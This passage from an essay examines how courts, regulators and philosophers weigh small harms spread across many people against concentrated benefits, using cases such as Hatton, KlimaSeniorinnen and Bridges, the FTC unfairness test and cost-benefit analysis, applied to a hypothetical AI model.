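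Alexy allows finer scales, but the choice of scale can change the verdict. His nine-grade version doubles the score at each step, from 1 for a trivial interference to 256 for an extremely serious one. If the weakest evidence is weighted at ¼, the worst harm scores 256 × ¼ = 64 and outweighs a mid-range moderate benefit at 16. With a nine-grade evidence scale that runs down to 1/256, the same harm scores 1 and loses. Alexy could answer that the numbers only illustrate judgements that a court must justify in words. That is fair, but it means the formula can't settle a case in which judges disagree about the grades.

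### Can one scale measure different rights?

Some critics doubt that judges can grade rights at all. Alexy quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively" because it has no rational standards. A related objection is that free speech and personal dignity have no common unit, so nobody can say how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

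Alexy replies that courts compare how important the two interests are under the constitution, rather than comparing the interests directly. This requires only a shared point of view and a rough scale. People who argue about the correct reading of a constitution already assume they share a point of view, since otherwise neither side could be wrong.

His main example is a German case about a satirical magazine that twice insulted a paraplegic army officer. A lower court had awarded the officer 12,000 marks in damages, which the Constitutional Court regarded as a serious interference with free expression. It judged the first insult, "born Murderer", to be a moderate or even light injury because the magazine had given similar silly labels to many public figures, so damages for it were disproportionate. The court upheld the damages for the second insult, which it considered a serious injury because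 it mocked the officer's disability and humiliated him.

The example shows that judges can rank very different harms and give reasons that others can examine. It is weaker evidence that judges would agree in a new field. German courts had many earlier decisions on insults to draw on, but there is no comparable case law on, say, a small loss of privacy for everyone who uses the internet.

The objection may also matter less to courts than to Alexy's theory, because a flaw in his formula is not necessarily a flaw in the proportionality test. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his account only partly fits the Constitutional Court's case law and does not suit the decisions in which the court strikes down a statute.

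### Night flights at Heathrow

In *Hatton*, the Strasbourg court had to weigh a national economic benefit against a disturbance spread over many homes. In 1993 the British government introduced a new quota for night flights at Heathrow, which let airlines choose between fewer noisy aircraft and more quiet ones. Eight people living near the airport or under its flight paths complained that the noise ruined their sleep. One of them, Ruth Hatton, lived almost 12 kilometres from the nearest runway. Her doctor prescribed antidepressants after months of interrupted sleep, and she later moved away.

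The government relied on a 1992 field study of 400 people living near four airports. The average person woke about 18 times a night even without aircraft, and the flights added very little. However, 2 to 3% of participants were over 60% more sensitive than average. On the other side, the airlines calculated that a typical daily night flight earned between £70 million and £175 million a year in revenue and up to £15 million in profit.

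In 2001, a chamber of seven judges ruled for the residents by five votes to two. It criticised the government for failing to assess for itself how much night flights contributed to the economy, and for ignoring people who could not get to sleep in the first place.

The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that can rehear important cases, took the opposite view in 2003 by twelve votes to five. It let the government rely on average disturbance. It had seen several studies of the economic value of night flights. None gave the cost of ending particular flights, but the court thought it was reasonable to assume that night flights helped the economy to some extent. It also found it "difficult, if not impossible" to separate the aviation industry's interests from the country's. It reasoned that house prices had not fallen, so the most sensitive residents could move away without losing money. It also held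 that the government did not need complete data, since it had commissioned research, consulted the public and reviewed the restrictions regularly.

The residents did win their separate claim that they had lacked an effective remedy, because British courts at the time could not examine whether the flights were a justified limit on their rights.

Five judges dissented on the main question. They objected that the government's economic case rested on reports by the aviation industry, and that nobody had shown how much the economy would suffer from fewer night flights. They also found it inconsistent to count passengers' discomfort while playing down residents' as "subjective". In their view, human rights exist partly to protect small minorities who differ from the average.

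On the evidence, the dissenters had the stronger argument. A wide margin of appreciation gives a court a reason to accept how a government weighs a benefit, but the government should first estimate the size of that benefit. The majority's approach lets a concentrated benefit count as a public one even if no one has measured the public's share.

### The Swiss climate case

In *Hatton*, everyone could identify the airport and the people it kept awake. Climate change has countless sources and affects the whole population, which makes it harder to say who may complain. The Convention requires applicants to show that they are victims and does not let just anyone sue in the public interest.

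In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little to cut greenhouse gas emissions and so exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The association had more than 2,000 members, all women, with an average age of 73.

The court was concerned that anybody could use it to change general policy if everyone at risk counted as a victim, and that a government could neglect an obvious danger without challenge if hardly anyone did. It decided that, to count as a victim, an individual must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection. It set this threshold "especially high".

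All four women's claims failed. Three had described health problems during heatwaves and supplied medical records, but the court saw no critical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat. The court accepted that older women were at particular risk, but belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. The more widely a harm spreads, the harder this makes it to complain, because each applicant has to distinguish their case from that of everyone else who suffers the harm.

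The association could sue without showing that its members met the test for individuals. One of the court's two main reasons was that climate cases are complicated and expensive and their outcome affects many people, so an association may be the only realistic way to bring one. The other was that future generations will bear much of the harm but have no say in present decisions. To limit who could sue, the court required an association to be lawfully established, to have the purpose of defending the human rights of the people affected, and to be qualified to represent them.

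The judges ruled for the association, finding a breach of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). Switzerland had aimed to cut its emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020 but had averaged a cut of only about 11% between 2013 and 2020, and its law set no target for the period after 2024. The court left states a wide margin in choosing how to cut emissions, but a narrower one on whether to act and what goals to set. In *Hatton*, it had given British ministers a wide margin throughout.

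The ruling on associations remains contentious. Sefkow-Werner's *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (2025) criticises the court for treating victims and their representatives inconsistently. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* reports that the Swiss government rejected wider rights for associations to sue in climate cases.

### How far the two judgments reach AI

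Neither case concerned AI, so their reasoning applies only by analogy. It offers little to people who suffer small harms, because under Article 8 a harm must reach a minimum level of severity. The court rejects complaints about environmental nuisances that are negligible compared with the ordinary hazards of city life. A loss of €3 a year would almost certainly be too small. In cases about facial recognition, such as the British *Bridges* case, and about mass data retention, courts have more directly considered whether many slight intrusions add up.

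*Hatton* would be more useful to a government whose rules let banks, employers and public agencies use an AI system that makes serious mistakes about a small minority. The government could cite the average error rate and assume some economic benefit. But it could hardly argue that the minority could avoid the harm by moving, because the same system might be in use throughout the country. The government would also need a record of research, consultation and review like the one at Heathrow, where restrictions on night flights dated back to 1962.

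The court accepts complaints about future harm, such as a speculative disaster, only in highly exceptional circumstances. Applicants need convincing evidence that the harm is likely to affect them personally, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, a disputed figure, would probably not be enough.

An association might try to bring the case instead. Like climate cases, AI cases would be complex and expensive, and future generations could suffer. However, the court limited its rule on associations to climate change. It relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, and on treaties in which states had already committed to cutting emissions. There is no equally strong scientific consensus on AI risk, and no treaty sets comparable targets.

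In one respect, though, AI is an easier case than climate change, because a dangerous model has an identifiable developer, much as a polluting factory has an owner. The court's older environmental cases require states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, with rules that match the level of risk. A state with no rules for such models would be in a weaker position than one with imperfect rules. But the right to life in Article 2 applies only if the risk is "real and imminent", so applicants might have to wait until the danger was close.

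Societal harm fits the case law least well. Griffin argues that individual rights are poorly suited to systemic problems with no particular victim, such as social media platforms reinforcing stereotypes that appeal to advertisers. *KlimaSeniorinnen* partly addresses this criticism, since the association did not need a member who qualified as a victim to bring its case. But it still had to represent people whose own health or well-being was at risk, and an association concerned with the integrity of elections would have trouble finding such people.

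### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but Murray argues that human rights law already requires states to assess the likely effects of an AI system in advance, because they cannot otherwise be sure of avoiding violations. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires such an assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment, for some uses of AI that the Act classifies as high-risk.

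The duty to do an assessment falls on the organisation that uses the system, not its developer. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. A private employer that buys a biased hiring tool does not normally have to do an assessment. When many organisations use the same system, each assesses its own use, so nobody has to assess the combined effects.

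The duty does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed GDPR changes. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Article 27 concerns stand-alone systems, so organisations have until December 2027 to comply.

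Weighing an AI system's benefits against its harm to rights requires measuring that harm, which lawyers find hard to define. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, explain that risk is a matter of degree, while lawyers traditionally treat a right as either violated or not. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to 1 in 100 applicants because of their ethnic origin. The bank can estimate how often this happens, but it has no obvious unit for how badly each refusal damages the right to equal treatment. The applicant's financial loss is only part of the harm, because the discrimination would be wrong even if another bank offered the same loan the next day.

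EU legislation is inconsistent about what to measure. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but its Article 27 refers to the "impact on fundamental rights". The GDPR refers to risks to rights and freedoms, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, refers to negative effects on the exercise of rights. Malgieri and Santos criticize existing assessment methods for explaining severity with words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which merely restate the question. The same criticism applies to Alexy's "light", "moderate" and "serious" wherever earlier court decisions have not clarified them.

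Malgieri and Santos propose treating interferences with rights as a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violations. Assessors would place a case on it using a list of parameters that cover effects on individuals, groups and society. Alexy's formula has no separate term for effects on groups and society. But a list of parameters does not by itself determine how much each one counts, so two banks with the same system could still disagree about how serious its mistakes are.

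## Adding up small harms to many people

If an AI model costs 100 million people €3 each, a court could compare the model's benefits with one person's €3 or with the total of €300 million. Using the total is aggregation, which means adding together harms to different people before comparing them with a benefit. Judges in human rights cases have been reluctant to aggregate slight harms, while American consumer regulators do it openly.

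### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The leading British case is the Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The force had mounted live facial recognition cameras on vans and poles to check faces against watchlists of 400 to 800 people. If the software found no match, it deleted the facial data immediately and no officer saw it. Over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, the cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of them of people who were of no interest to the police.

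Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff. The first time was on a busy shopping street just before Christmas 2017, when the system flagged ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. The second was at a defence exhibition the following March, where the system picked out someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier.

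A lower court held that the police had struck a fair balance because the intrusion on Bridges was very limited. On appeal, his barrister argued that the lower court should also have counted the intrusion on everyone else who was there on those two days. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the effect on each of the others was as negligible as the effect on Bridges and did not become weightier because many people shared it. The judges wrote that weighing the effects was "not a question of simple multiplication" but called for judgement.

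This passage carries less authority than its wording suggests. Bridges had already won because the police rules left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where, so the court acknowledged that it did not strictly need to rule on proportionality. It also accepted that judges might properly consider the impact on everyone when somebody challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, whereas Bridges had complained about two particular deployments and their effect on him.

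The reasoning is also lopsided, because the court added up the benefits to the whole community but weighed them against the rights of only one person. Each resident of Cardiff gains very little from two arrests, and the benefit looks substantial only because so many residents share it. The judges could reply that rights belong to individuals and that a court should not weigh them in aggregate. But that principle normally protects one person's rights from being overridden for the benefit of many, and here it meant that the court did not count the losses of the many.

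### The challenge to the London police

The Metropolitan Police now use the technology on a much larger scale. According to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, the force scanned 4.2 million faces in London in 2025. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, and a community worker, Shaun Thompson, challenged the force's policy in the High Court in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). Near London Bridge, the system had mistaken Thompson for his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

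The claimants argued only that the policy gave officers too much discretion, particularly over where to put the cameras, so that its effects were not foreseeable. They accepted that the police had the power to use facial recognition and did not argue that its use was disproportionate. On 21 April 2026 the judges held that the policy was clear enough and dismissed the claim.

The High Court therefore had no need to decide whether the *Bridges* passage about multiplication was right, and repeated it as relevant background. When the claimants' barrister argued that the effect on vast numbers of innocent people was critical, the court replied that Londoners could reasonably foresee when the police would use the cameras. The Court of Appeal had left open whether harms could be added up for general measures, such as a policy, so a challenge on proportionality could have settled the point.

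William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, also criticises the narrowness of the claim and reports that Thompson intends to appeal. An appeal on the same grounds would probably leave the question open again. More generally, Baghdasaryan (2025) points out in *Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law* that human rights bodies usually assess the specific facts of a case, which makes it hard for them to deal with harms that build up gradually.

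Under the London policy, the police themselves must consider how many people a deployment affects. The more people it affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. The High Court cited this rule as one of the policy's safeguards, but the rule sets no limit. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about 2,700 people for every arrest, and officers who followed the rule could still disagree about whether that was too many.

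Large numbers also turn a rare error into a regular event. From January to early September 2024, the London system gave one false alert for every 33,435 faces. At that rate, 4.2 million scans a year would produce about 126 false alerts, although the police have changed the matching threshold since the start of that period. Anyone whom officers stop and threaten with arrest has a serious individual complaint, which a court can hear without adding up harms to other people.

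### Data retention across Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union seemed to give more weight to the number of people affected when it struck down an EU directive in 2014. The directive required telecoms companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not of what they said. An Irish campaign group challenged it, as did more than 11,000 people in Austria, according to the court's judgment in *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014). The lawyers Bradley and Young explain that the court faulted the directive partly for covering all users without exception. The directive therefore interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population".

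The court considered the intrusion serious for each person, because the records could reveal people's daily habits, movements and relationships in detail. It did not have to decide whether negligible intrusions add up to a serious one when they affect everyone, though that phrase might suggest that they do.

The court used the directive's reach mainly to show that it went further than necessary, since it covered people with no connection to serious crime. Opponents of mass surveillance can use the same argument to get around *Bridges*. A government that scans a whole city to find people who visit only two districts would have trouble showing that this is necessary, even if each scan is trivial and nobody adds up the harm. The argument fails if the system has to cover everybody to achieve its purpose.

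### Small injuries in American consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices. Its policy statement (FTC, 1980) set three conditions for calling an injury to consumers unfair. The injury must be substantial, consumers must not be reasonably able to avoid it, and it must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote these conditions into law in 1994 (15 U.S.C. § 45(n)). An FTC speech describes this change as part of a return to cost-benefit analysis.

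The FTC can add up losses of a few dollars each across many people before deciding whether the harm is trivial. Its statement excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", but under a footnote, an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

A federal appeals court approved this approach in *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988). Orkin, a pest control company, had promised about 200,000 customers a fixed annual renewal fee and later raised it. The increases brought in more than $7 million over four years, or roughly $35 per customer. The court agreed with the FTC that the injury was substantial, even though each customer lost little in any one year.

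Adding up small harms satisfies only the first condition of the FTC's unfairness test. The FTC must still compare the injury with the benefits, and the result can depend on which benefits it counts. In its 2014 case against Apple over purchases that children made in apps without their parents' permission, the FTC's majority considered the benefits of the billing practice, not those of Apple's products as a whole. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend careless handling of users' data by citing its model's overall benefits to them. The FTC has also applied the test to Rytr, an AI writing tool, although that dispute was mostly about whether the harm would happen.

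The test is better suited to financial losses than to violations of rights. Dollars lost by different customers are easy to add, but under the 1980 statement, emotional effects do not ordinarily make a practice unfair. People in Cardiff might have reported feeling watched, but it would be difficult to count that feeling as an injury under the test, however many of them shared it.

### Compensation for small data harms

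A court that awards compensation has to decide whether a small harm deserves any money and whether millions of people can claim together. It does not need to compare the developer's benefits with anyone's harm.

The CJEU ruled on compensation for minor harms in *Österreichische Post* (2023). The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from information such as where they lived. One man was offended to learn that it had linked him with a particular party and asked for €1,000, although the company had not shared this information with anyone else. The CJEU held that claimants must show actual damage, not just a breach of the GDPR, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

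Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this case law to Facebook in November 2024. Strangers had used Facebook's contact search to match phone numbers with profiles, and data on about 533 million users later appeared online. The court held that losing control of personal data is damage in itself, even if nobody misuses the data and the claimant suffers no anxiety. It suggested that around €100 might be appropriate for the loss of control alone. At that rate, six million successful claimants would receive €600 million in total, as much as the invented model in the running example brings in each year.

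The UK Supreme Court made claims of this kind much harder in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, accused Google of secretly tracking more than four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for every user without examining individual cases. At the suggested £750 each, the claim would have come to about £3 billion. The court decided that the Data Protection Act 1998 did not compensate people for losing control over their data unless they proved financial loss or distress. It also required evidence of what Google had done with each person's data. Lloyd had avoided individual evidence by relying only on facts that were true of every user, but those facts did not show more than trivial harm to anyone.

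The ruling concerned an older statute and does not decide how British courts should treat claims under the current law. Still, it shows why a mass claim can fail even when some of the people it covers suffered real harm. To treat everyone alike, the claimant has to base the claim on the least affected person's experience, which a court may value at nothing. Examining each person separately would reveal the larger losses, but would often cost more than the compensation.

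The German approach has the opposite weakness. A standard €100 makes it easier to claim but hardly measures anyone's loss, and with enough claimants the total could far exceed the harm. Neither court raised the value of one person's claim on the ground that others had suffered too. The total grows only if more people claim, and most people with a small loss never will, for the reasons Olson and Smuha give.

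### Parfit and imperceptible harm

Philosophers disagree about whether small harms should be added up at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button. Each press increases the electric current to a thousand victims by too little for any of them to notice, but after all thousand presses, every victim is in severe pain. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly, even though his press made nobody feel worse, because together the torturers cause terrible suffering.

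The main objection is that pain is a matter of how things feel, so a press whose effect nobody can feel does not seem to make anyone's pain worse. If so, it is hard to explain what any particular torturer has done wrong. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) answers that the victim would describe the pain differently at the start and at the end, so at least one press in between must have changed the description. Nobody knows in advance which one, so each torturer risks causing a noticeable harm. Kagan's critics reply that if the change is gradual, there may be no single press that changes the description.

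In Parfit's example, many torturers each do a little harm to the same victims. They are like hundreds of separate companies that each collect a little data about the same person. Any one company could say that its own contribution made no difference, but together they build a detailed picture of that person's life. A single AI developer that takes €3 from each of 100 million people is a different case, because no one person bears the total.

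### Scanlon's transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues against adding up harms to different people. He imagines that Jones, a worker at a television station, is trapped under equipment and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many millions are watching. On his view, a principle has to be justifiable to each person, and no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

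Most people agree about Jones, but the reasoning is hard to apply consistently. Alastair Norcross points out in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet few people think a government must impose one. Apparently, a small convenience to each of many drivers outweighs some deaths. A defender of Scanlon could answer that every driver accepts a small risk in return for faster journeys, whereas Jones is already in agony. This answer works less well for pedestrians who never drive, or for people who face risks from an AI model they do not use.

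In Jones's case, a large harm to one person is weighed against small benefits to many. Scanlon's argument would also protect a man whom a facial recognition system wrongly sends to prison, even if the system saved millions of travellers a minute each. But the same argument favours the developer when a few people gain a lot and many lose a little. An investor who stands to gain €1 million has more at stake than any one person who would lose €3, however many such people there are.

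Scanlon has two ways to soften this result. He considers people's reasons, not just money, so an extra million may matter less to a rich investor than to someone else. He also asks what would happen if everyone followed the principle. If 500 developers could each take €3 a year from the same people, each person would lose €1,500 a year. Scanlon's theory allows adding up losses within one person's life, because that person can complain about the whole €1,500.

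### Limited aggregation

Some philosophers look for a middle position. Alex Voorhoeve, for example, argues in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) that people's claims add up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. Saving a large number of people from paralysis could therefore take priority over saving one life, but curing any number of people's headaches could not.

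This fits most people's intuitions, but it can rank options in a circle. Suppose a rescuer can save one person from death, a thousand people from losing a leg, or ten million people from a broken finger. Losing a leg is relevant to death, so the thousand take priority over the one. If a broken finger is relevant to losing a leg, the ten million take priority over the thousand. But a broken finger is not relevant to death, so the one person takes priority over the ten million.

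Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on which options are available. That would be awkward for regulators, who often compare proposals two at a time, because the order of comparison could determine which one wins. They would also have to decide how small a claim can be before it stops counting, and they could adjust that cut-off to reach the answer they wanted.

### Judging large numbers by intuition

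The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* preferred judgement to multiplication, but experiments give some reason to doubt that people's judgement takes account of large numbers. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in a study of how people value natural resources, asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The groups read the same description with different numbers of birds:

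| Birds saved | Average amount each person would pay |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

People would pay, on average, only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, so the amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Psychologists call this scope neglect. Daniel Kahneman and others have suggested that people imagine a single bird soaked in oil and respond to that image, however many birds there are.

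One reason to be careful with this result is that nobody had to pay. The researchers also described the birds as a percentage of the population, and even 200,000 was only about 2%, so the three cases may have seemed similar. Exxon funded the research while facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable. Later reviews found that answers to many other surveys did change with scale, though often less than proportionally.

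Unlike the people in the survey, judges also hear argument and give reasons, but the study is still a warning for anyone who relies on an overall impression. An official who wants to reject simple multiplication can first work out the total and then explain why it should count for less. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the official deliberately discounted the number or never really took it in.

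### The €3 loss under the rival rules

To compare individuals in the running example, suppose the developer's €400 million a year is split among 4 million shareholders at €100 each, and the users' €200 million among 20 million people at €10 each. The table ignores the possible disaster and shows the results if the €3 loss falls on 100 million people or on 300 million.

| Rule | 100 million people lose €3 | 300 million people lose €3 |
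|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses | Allowed: +€300 million | Rejected: −€300 million |
| Follow *Bridges* and count one person's loss | Allowed | Allowed |
| Apply the FTC test and count only users' benefits | Rejected: −€100 million | Rejected: −€700 million |
| Compare the largest individual gain and loss, as Scanlon's argument suggests | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use limited aggregation, if €3 is relevant to €100 | Allowed | Rejected |
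| Use limited aggregation, if €3 is not relevant to €100 | Allowed | Allowed |

Full aggregation is the only rule in the table that always counts the profits and always makes the size of the balance depend on the number of people. Losses equal profits at 200 million people, when both are €600 million.

The FTC test is stricter because the developer's profit is not in itself a benefit to consumers or competition. The FTC does consider the cost of a remedy, including to the company. If it treated the lost €400 million as a cost of banning the model, the model would pass in the first column but still fail in the second. The FTC could also order the developer to stop only the practice that causes the €3 loss, which might cost far less than a ban.

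The *Bridges* row assumes that a court would look at one person's complaint and treat €3 as negligible. If the 100 million people challenged a general policy that allowed such models, the court could consider all their losses. It would then have to decide whether to add them up, which neither the Court of Appeal nor the High Court has yet done.

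## How cost-benefit analysis counts gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis adds up every gain and loss, whoever bears it. The €3 losses therefore count in full, and so do the developer's profits. Regulators use the method mainly to decide whether a proposed rule is worth what it costs.

### From baseline to net benefit

Suppose a regulator is deciding what to do about the invented model, which is already on the market. The analyst starts with the baseline, which is what would happen without a new rule. The developer and users would keep gaining €600 million a year, while 100 million people lost €3 each. The choice of baseline can determine the result. If users of a banned model would switch to a rival's model that causes the same losses, a ban would achieve little.

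The analyst then sets out the options. The regulator could ban the model, or it could order a fix that costs the developer €50 million a year and cuts each person's loss from €3 to €1. For each option, the analyst lists the effects that differ from the baseline and puts a price on them. Some effects have a market price, such as an hour of a programmer's time. For others, economists use people's behaviour, or surveys like the one about birds in oil ponds, to estimate what people would pay to gain the benefit or avoid the harm.

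The net benefit of an option is its benefits minus its costs. The table assumes that the fix does nothing about the possible disaster.

| Option | Net benefit without the disaster | Net benefit with the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | €0 |
| Ban the model | −€300 million | +€200 million |
| Order the fix | +€150 million | +€150 million |

A regulator that left the disaster out of its analysis and considered no intervention other than a ban would do nothing, and would miss the €150 million a year available from the fix. If the analysis includes the disaster, the ban is the best option by €50 million.

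Costs and benefits often arise in different years, so analysts discount later ones, partly because money invested today would grow. An effect worth B in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the discount rate. A loss of €1 billion in 50 years counts as €372 million at a rate of 2%, €228 million at 3% and €34 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters most for harms that build up slowly, and Smuha expects many societal harms to build up this way.

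### Winners who could pay but need not

A change can have a positive net benefit even if some people lose from it. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the usual justification for such changes in 1939. Under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they pay no compensation.

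The invented model meets this criterion if the disaster is left aside. The developer and users could pay €3 to each of the 100 million people and keep €300 million. They would probably pay nothing, but that would not change the result of the analysis. The criterion also leaves out the cost of making the payments. If each payment cost €4 to process, the winners could not afford to compensate everyone.

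Cost-benefit analysis counts only totals, so it makes no difference how concentrated a benefit is. The €400 million in profit counts the same whether it goes to one owner or to 4 million shareholders with €100 each. Prices based on willingness to pay also favour the rich, who can offer more for a benefit that others want just as much.

Defenders of the criterion reply that a government makes thousands of decisions, and that people who lose from one will gain from others. This is plausible if the winners change from one decision to the next, but less so if a handful of AI developers keep winning and the same public bears the small losses each time.

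The test also has a technical problem. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and then, once it has been made, reversing it can pass too, because the change alters prices and people's wealth. This hardly matters for a single product, but it might for an AI system that transformed a whole economy.

### Distributional weights

Economists have proposed correcting for unequal incomes by giving more weight to a euro that goes to a poorer person. The usual formula is:

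weight = (median income ÷ person's income)ᵉ

The exponent e describes how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. The US government suggested 1.4 in its 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which the next administration withdrew. With that exponent, a person with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.6, and a person with twice the median gets 0.38.

The table leaves out the disaster and assumes that the invented model's users and the people it harms all have median incomes, while its shareholders are richer.

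| Shareholders' income | Weight | Weighted profit | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the median | 1 | €400 million | +€300 million |
| Twice the median | 0.38 | €152 million | +€52 million |
| Four times the median | 0.14 | €57 million | −€43 million |

The model no longer passes the cost-benefit test once its shareholders earn about 2.7 times the median income. The weights depend on people's incomes, not on how concentrated the profits are. If pension funds held the shares on behalf of ordinary workers, the weights would change little, even though all the profit came from one company.

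The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the best-known case against weights in 1994, arguing that governments should redistribute money through income tax and use legal rules to maximise the total. A rule that shifts money from rich to poor discourages work much as a tax does, and it also distorts the activity it regulates. On this view, a government should allow the profitable model and tax the developer's shareholders.

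The argument is strong if the government then raises the tax. Olson's account of collective action gives a reason to doubt that it will, since 100 million people with €3 each at stake are unlikely to organise and demand it. Some of them may also live in countries where the shareholders pay no tax.

Another objection is that choosing the exponent is a value judgement that can decide the outcome. If e is 1 instead of 1.4, shareholders on four times the median income get a weight of 0.25, and the invented model breaks exactly even. An official who wanted a particular answer could choose an exponent that produced it. But leaving out weights is also a value judgement, because it treats a euro as equally valuable to everyone.

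In comments published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, American business groups asked the government to withdraw its 2023 draft and make only "objective, technical updates" with support from both parties. Academic opinion was more favourable to a revision. Cordes, one of the eight experts who reviewed the draft for the government, considered a revision justified but had some reservations, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

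### Pricing small risks of death

Cost-benefit analysis is very good at counting one kind of diffuse harm, a small risk of death spread across many people. Suppose an AI system exposes 100 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each person could reasonably ignore such a risk, and a court looking for a serious individual injury might find none. But a cost-benefit analysis multiplies the risk by the number of people exposed and counts 100 expected deaths.

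Analysts price expected deaths using the value of a statistical life, a dollar figure based on small reductions in the risk of death across a population. American agencies set their own figures, and the Department of Transportation's for 2024 is $13.7 million. At that value, 100 expected deaths among 100 million people at risk cost $1.37 billion, or only $13.70 per person.

Economists derive the figure largely from wages in dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,370, then 10,000 of them together receive $13.7 million, and on average one of them dies. The figure therefore reflects what people accept for small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. It could understate how much people object to being endangered by an AI system, since, unlike these workers, they may not know about the risk or be paid for it.

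Agencies generally assign the same value to avoiding a given risk for everyone, although rich people would pay more than poor people to avoid it. This works like an implicit distributional weight, but few people who object to explicit weights object to it.

Cost-benefit analysis assigns the same cost to risks with the same expected number of deaths. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people comes to 100 expected deaths, so it costs $1.37 billion, the same as 100 certain deaths. Many people would consider the risk of disaster worse, because a disaster would destroy whole communities at once.

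### Effects that nobody has priced

A cost-benefit total includes only the effects that analysts have given a monetary value. They can describe the others in words, and official guidance usually calls for this. But if a report gives a net benefit of €300 million and adds that the model "may weaken trust in elections", an official can't tell whether the possible harm outweighs the benefit. The unpriced effect then counts as zero unless the official deliberately takes it into account.

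Leaving out effects that have no market price does not always favour developers. A better translation tool might help migrants deal with doctors and schools, and that benefit may not have been priced either. The bias tends to run against whichever side has fewer effects with a market price. When a government considers regulating AI, a company's compliance costs are mostly wages and fees, which are easy to look up, while the rule's benefits may include privacy, fairness and accountability, which are harder to price.

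Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis does not easily fit AI rules, because the rules' costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm from AI could be close to existential. They recommend treating a rule as an investment that the government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. An analyst who compares only a permanent rule with no rule misses the value of keeping those choices open.

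### The American rules

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant new rules. Agencies may adopt a rule only if they conclude that its benefits "justify" its costs. This is a looser standard than requiring the benefits to exceed the costs in dollars, and under the order, effects that are hard to quantify can be essential to consider. A White House office reviews the analysis. In February 2025, President Trump extended this review to independent regulators such as the FTC.

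The details are in Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. The original 2003 text served for 20 years, according to Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, before the Biden administration replaced it that November. The changes affected several choices that matter for diffuse and distant harms:

| Choice | 2003 text | 2023 text |
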